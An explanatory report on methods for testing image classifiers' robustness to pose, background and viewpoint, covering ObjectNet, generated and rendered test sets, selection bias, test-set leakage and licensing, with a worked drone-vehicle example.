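For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes. A program randomly chose the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations for the object, and the camera angle (from the side, from above or at 45 degrees). A phone app showed the rotation by laying a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, over the camera's view, and the worker lined up the object with the box. Workers could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

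The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000 of them, covering 313 classes. In 23% of cases, workers without the right object had photographed a screen. At about 1.5 minutes per object and $10 an hour, a photograph cost 25 cents, or 48 cents for each one kept. Workers' pay was therefore only about $24,000, but the whole process took nearly four years, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). Dan Gutfreund, one of the researchers, said the team spent most of this time developing the method.

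ObjectNet is a random sample and has few matched pairs. The rooms, viewpoints and rotations make 600 combinations, but a class has only about 160 photographs, so at least 73% of its combinations are missing. If a photograph shows a teapot lying on its side, there is usually no matching photograph of the same teapot upright.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 recognised 29% of the objects, while seven people averaged about 95% in a preliminary test.

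The team blamed much of the drop on the controlled factors. For ResNet-152, it reported accuracy gaps between the best and worst levels of 15 points for room, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. However, it ranked the levels within each class before averaging, so the "best room" could be the kitchen for teapots and the bedroom for hammers. This produces a gap even if the room has no effect. At 29% accuracy and 40 photographs per room, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms, and about 10 points for three viewpoints. These estimates are a little high if some classes are much easier than others, but the reported effect of the room could still be mostly chance. Comparing average accuracy across all kitchens and all bedrooms would be a fairer test, and the labels make it possible.

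### Where newer models stand

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis by Borji, criticises the original tests for giving classifiers whole cluttered scenes instead of pictures cropped to the object. Most ObjectNet objects are near the middle of the photograph, so cropping to the centre has a similar effect, and later work on zooming found that this raises scores. Keeping the middle half of the width and height doubles the object's apparent size and removes three quarters of the picture, most of it background. Some of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from small objects and clutter, as well as odd angles.

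Newer models have closed most of the gap. *DINOv3* gives these scores for linear probes:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 |

SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learn from pictures and text, as CLIP does. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that its model scores 88.2% on ObjectNet and 85.4% on ImageNet when it matches pictures directly to class names. The ObjectNet score covers only the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, and choosing among 113 names is easier than among 1,000. The model scores 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes.

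Leinberger's ObjectNet scores are much lower, and the highest is 35.0%, for the large DINOv3. That model is smaller than the one in the table, and the thesis uses nearest neighbours, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the 44-point gap. It is also implausible that the gap arose because the thesis scored every ObjectNet photograph against ImageNet's labels. The shared classes contain 18,574 images, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), so even a perfect classifier would then score only 37%. To reach 35.0%, the large DINOv3 would have had to recognise 94% of the objects in those classes, while its bigger version recognises 79%.

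The cause is unclear. If the same fault lowered every model's score, the rank correlations between Leinberger's renderings and ObjectNet may still hold. The nearly equal average accuracies on the two sets are probably a coincidence.

### Labelling photographs that already exist

ImageNet-X, which Idrissi and colleagues released in 2022, adds labels for 16 factors, such as pose, background and lighting, to ImageNet's validation photographs. A researcher can use these labels to check whether a classifier makes more errors when, for example, something partly hides the object. The check needs no new photographs and covers all 1,000 classes.

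As *PUG* points out, labelled photographs let researchers measure average accuracy on realistic pictures but don't give them precise control. Photographs with an unusual pose may also tend to be darker or more cluttered, which is the same problem as with the cows on sand. Such labels are more useful for finding factors worth rendering. They can also show how common each factor is, which a renderer can't. To measure this, researchers should use photographs from the camera that the classifier will work with, because ImageNet's mix of scenes may be quite different.

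### Asking a generator for the picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a written prompt. ImageNet-D (2024) uses one to draw familiar objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. It contains only pictures that several classifiers got wrong and whose labels people then checked. It was the hardest of the 15 test sets in Leinberger's comparison, with an average score of 14.5% and a best score of 25.4%, from a fine-tuned CLIP model.

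Image generators sometimes ignore part of the prompt, so an image can match its class label but not its recorded material or background. People who check only the class will miss these errors, so they should also check the factor under test.

A generator can also change the object itself. ObjectCompose, another 2024 project, reduces this risk by starting from a real photograph, marking the object's outline and using a diffusion model to repaint only the background. The result usually looks less pasted together than images like those in ImageNet-9, which place a cut-out object on a new background. However, the object keeps the lighting of the original photograph, and the generator may extend the object beyond its outline, for example by giving a mug a second handle.

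In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) built a larger set from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes, using an image-editing model to give each photograph 20 new backgrounds. A medium-sized CLIP model scored 23.8 points lower on average on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. The drop was small or zero for three classes and more than 50 points for three others.

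Those losses combine the effect of a strange background with any damage from the editing. A useful control would use the same model to give each object a new but ordinary background, such as a different lake for a swan. If accuracy also fell sharply on those pictures, the editing would account for part of the losses.

### Pictures chosen because models fail on them

Keeping only pictures that a certain classifier gets wrong makes that classifier look worse than others. For example, ImageNet-A is a set of difficult photographs selected using a ResNet-50. In Leinberger's tests, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer scored almost the same on ObjectNet (15.2% and 15.7%), but 2.1% and 14.0% on ImageNet-A. The transformer may be somewhat more robust, since it also did better on drawings (37.3% against 24.2%), but the selection probably explains much of its nearly sevenfold lead on ImageNet-A.

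ImageNet-D keeps only images that several models misclassify, which makes the set less dependent on the weaknesses of one network. The set still favours a new model whose weaknesses differ from those of the models used to select the images.

Selection also makes failures look more common than they are. Ollikka and colleagues found that EfficientNet misclassified 14.5% of random poses, but nearly half of the rotated pictures they chose for their comparison with people. Also reporting the score on a random sample of the unselected pictures would avoid this confusion.

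A failure on a selected picture also does not reveal its cause. Agarwal and colleagues examined CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs split into an easy and a hard half according to CLIP's accuracy. The hard half is supposed to show the effect of unusual backgrounds. They hid groups of similar image patches from CLIP and measured how much the image's match with the label weakened, to see which parts of the image CLIP was using. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy half and 46.6% of the hard half, but the proportion of errors due to the background was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

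### Guiding a generator with a 3D scene

A renderer can supply a map of how far away each point is or which way each surface faces, and an image generator can then draw a photograph-like picture that follows the map. This helps control the viewpoint, because a prompt can't reliably specify a camera elevation of, for example, 60 degrees.

Adding this control tends to make the pictures look artificial. Real photographs rarely come with such maps, so developers use renderings to teach generators to follow the maps. Sobol, Sohn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realiz3D* that the generator then learns to associate the maps with an artificial look.

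Their remedy is to teach the generator the difference between real and synthetic pictures before it sees any maps. They add a small correction to the numbers X inside each block of the network:

X̃ = X + W₁W₂e

Here *e* is one of two learned vectors, "real" or "synthetic", and W₁ and W₂ are small learned matrices. This switch learns from both kinds of picture while the rest of the generator stays frozen. The generator then learns to follow maps by training on renderings of 120,000 3D models from four viewpoints each, while realistic pictures without maps help it keep its realistic style. Afterwards, a user can supply a map and set the switch to "real".

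With simpler versions of this training, the generator didn't always follow the map in "real" mode. Sobol and colleagues therefore use "synthetic" mode in selected early layers and steps, which mostly determine the picture's structure, and "real" mode in the later ones, which add detail. The user can adjust this balance between accuracy and realism.

They use the method to create views of objects and add surfaces to 3D models, not to test classifiers. In a test, a program could check outlines against the renderer's masks, as with translated renderings. But the generator might still change a van's paint or the sunlight between the side view and the top view, so people would also need to compare the two pictures.

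### Leaks and licences

Published test pictures can end up in the training data of later models, which makes those models' scores misleading. This has already happened with photographs. Barbu and colleagues mention that researchers found an overlap between ImageNet and a well-known set of bird pictures.

Every ObjectNet photograph has a thin red border to make leaks into training data easier to spot. Users must remove the border before testing but keep it when they post a picture online. It works only if people collecting training data look for it, and cropping removes it. The licence allows commercial use but forbids using the photographs to tune any model, according to Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page.

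One of the team's experiments suggests how much a model's score could rise if test photographs leaked into its training data. Retraining only the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet photographs per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 50%, and training on the test photographs themselves could raise it further.

A renderer can make new images for every test, with camera positions and backgrounds that aren't in any model's training data. The 3D objects may still have appeared in training data, because developers often train image generators on renderings from public collections such as Objaverse. Keeping some objects unpublished protects the test better than changing only the camera position and background. Once a rendered dataset such as PUG is online, its images can end up in training data, as with any other published dataset.

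Rendering also raises legal questions. Bordes and colleagues bought some of PUG's 3D models from Epic's store and took others from Sketchfab, and they remind users to comply with the terms of Epic and any other provider. In 2023, Sketchfab introduced a "NoAI" tag that lets makers forbid the use of their models in generative AI. A licence may therefore let a researcher render a chair for a private test but not publish the pictures for others to train on. Checking the licence before choosing a model avoids having to replace it later and render all its pictures again.

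### A drone that has to recognise vehicles from above

Suppose a company wants to know when its drone will misidentify vehicles. ObjectNet has no cars, because its workers could photograph only things they could easily move. An image generator could draw a van from above, but the company couldn't be sure of the angle.

Rendering is therefore the best place to start. With ten 3D models for each of five vehicle types, the company could combine five camera elevations, three road surfaces, three kinds of light, and a clear or partly hidden view of the vehicle. That makes 90 pictures per model and 4,500 in all, which would take 75 minutes to render at one picture a second.

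Suppose accuracy falls by 20 points between elevations of 45 and 90 degrees, but differs by only two between road surfaces. The company should then check the effect of elevation with a real camera. It could photograph 100 parked vehicles, with permission, from both angles at a distance of 20 metres. For the 45-degree view, the drone hovers 14 metres up and 14 metres to one side of the vehicle. Taking the two photographs one after the other keeps the vehicle, the ground and the light almost the same.

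If the classifier gets 25 vehicles right only at 45 degrees and five right only from overhead, the drop is 20 points, with this margin of error:

1.96 × √((0.30 − 0.20²) / 100) = 0.10

The real drop is therefore probably between 10 and 30 points, which confirms the weakness but doesn't measure it precisely. With only 25 vehicles, the margin would be about ±20 points, so the same drop could be due to chance.

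Generated images would be useful for scenes that the company can neither photograph nor model well, such as a flooded street. It could keep the vehicle from one of its photographs, have a generator redraw the road as flooded, and ask people to check the results.

The company should also label a few hundred random pictures from ordinary flights. These can reveal failures that the renderings missed and show how often the drone looks straight down. If 5% of pictures are taken from that angle, a 20-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by only one point. A smaller drop that affects half of all pictures, such as one caused by trees partly hiding vehicles, may be more urgent to fix.
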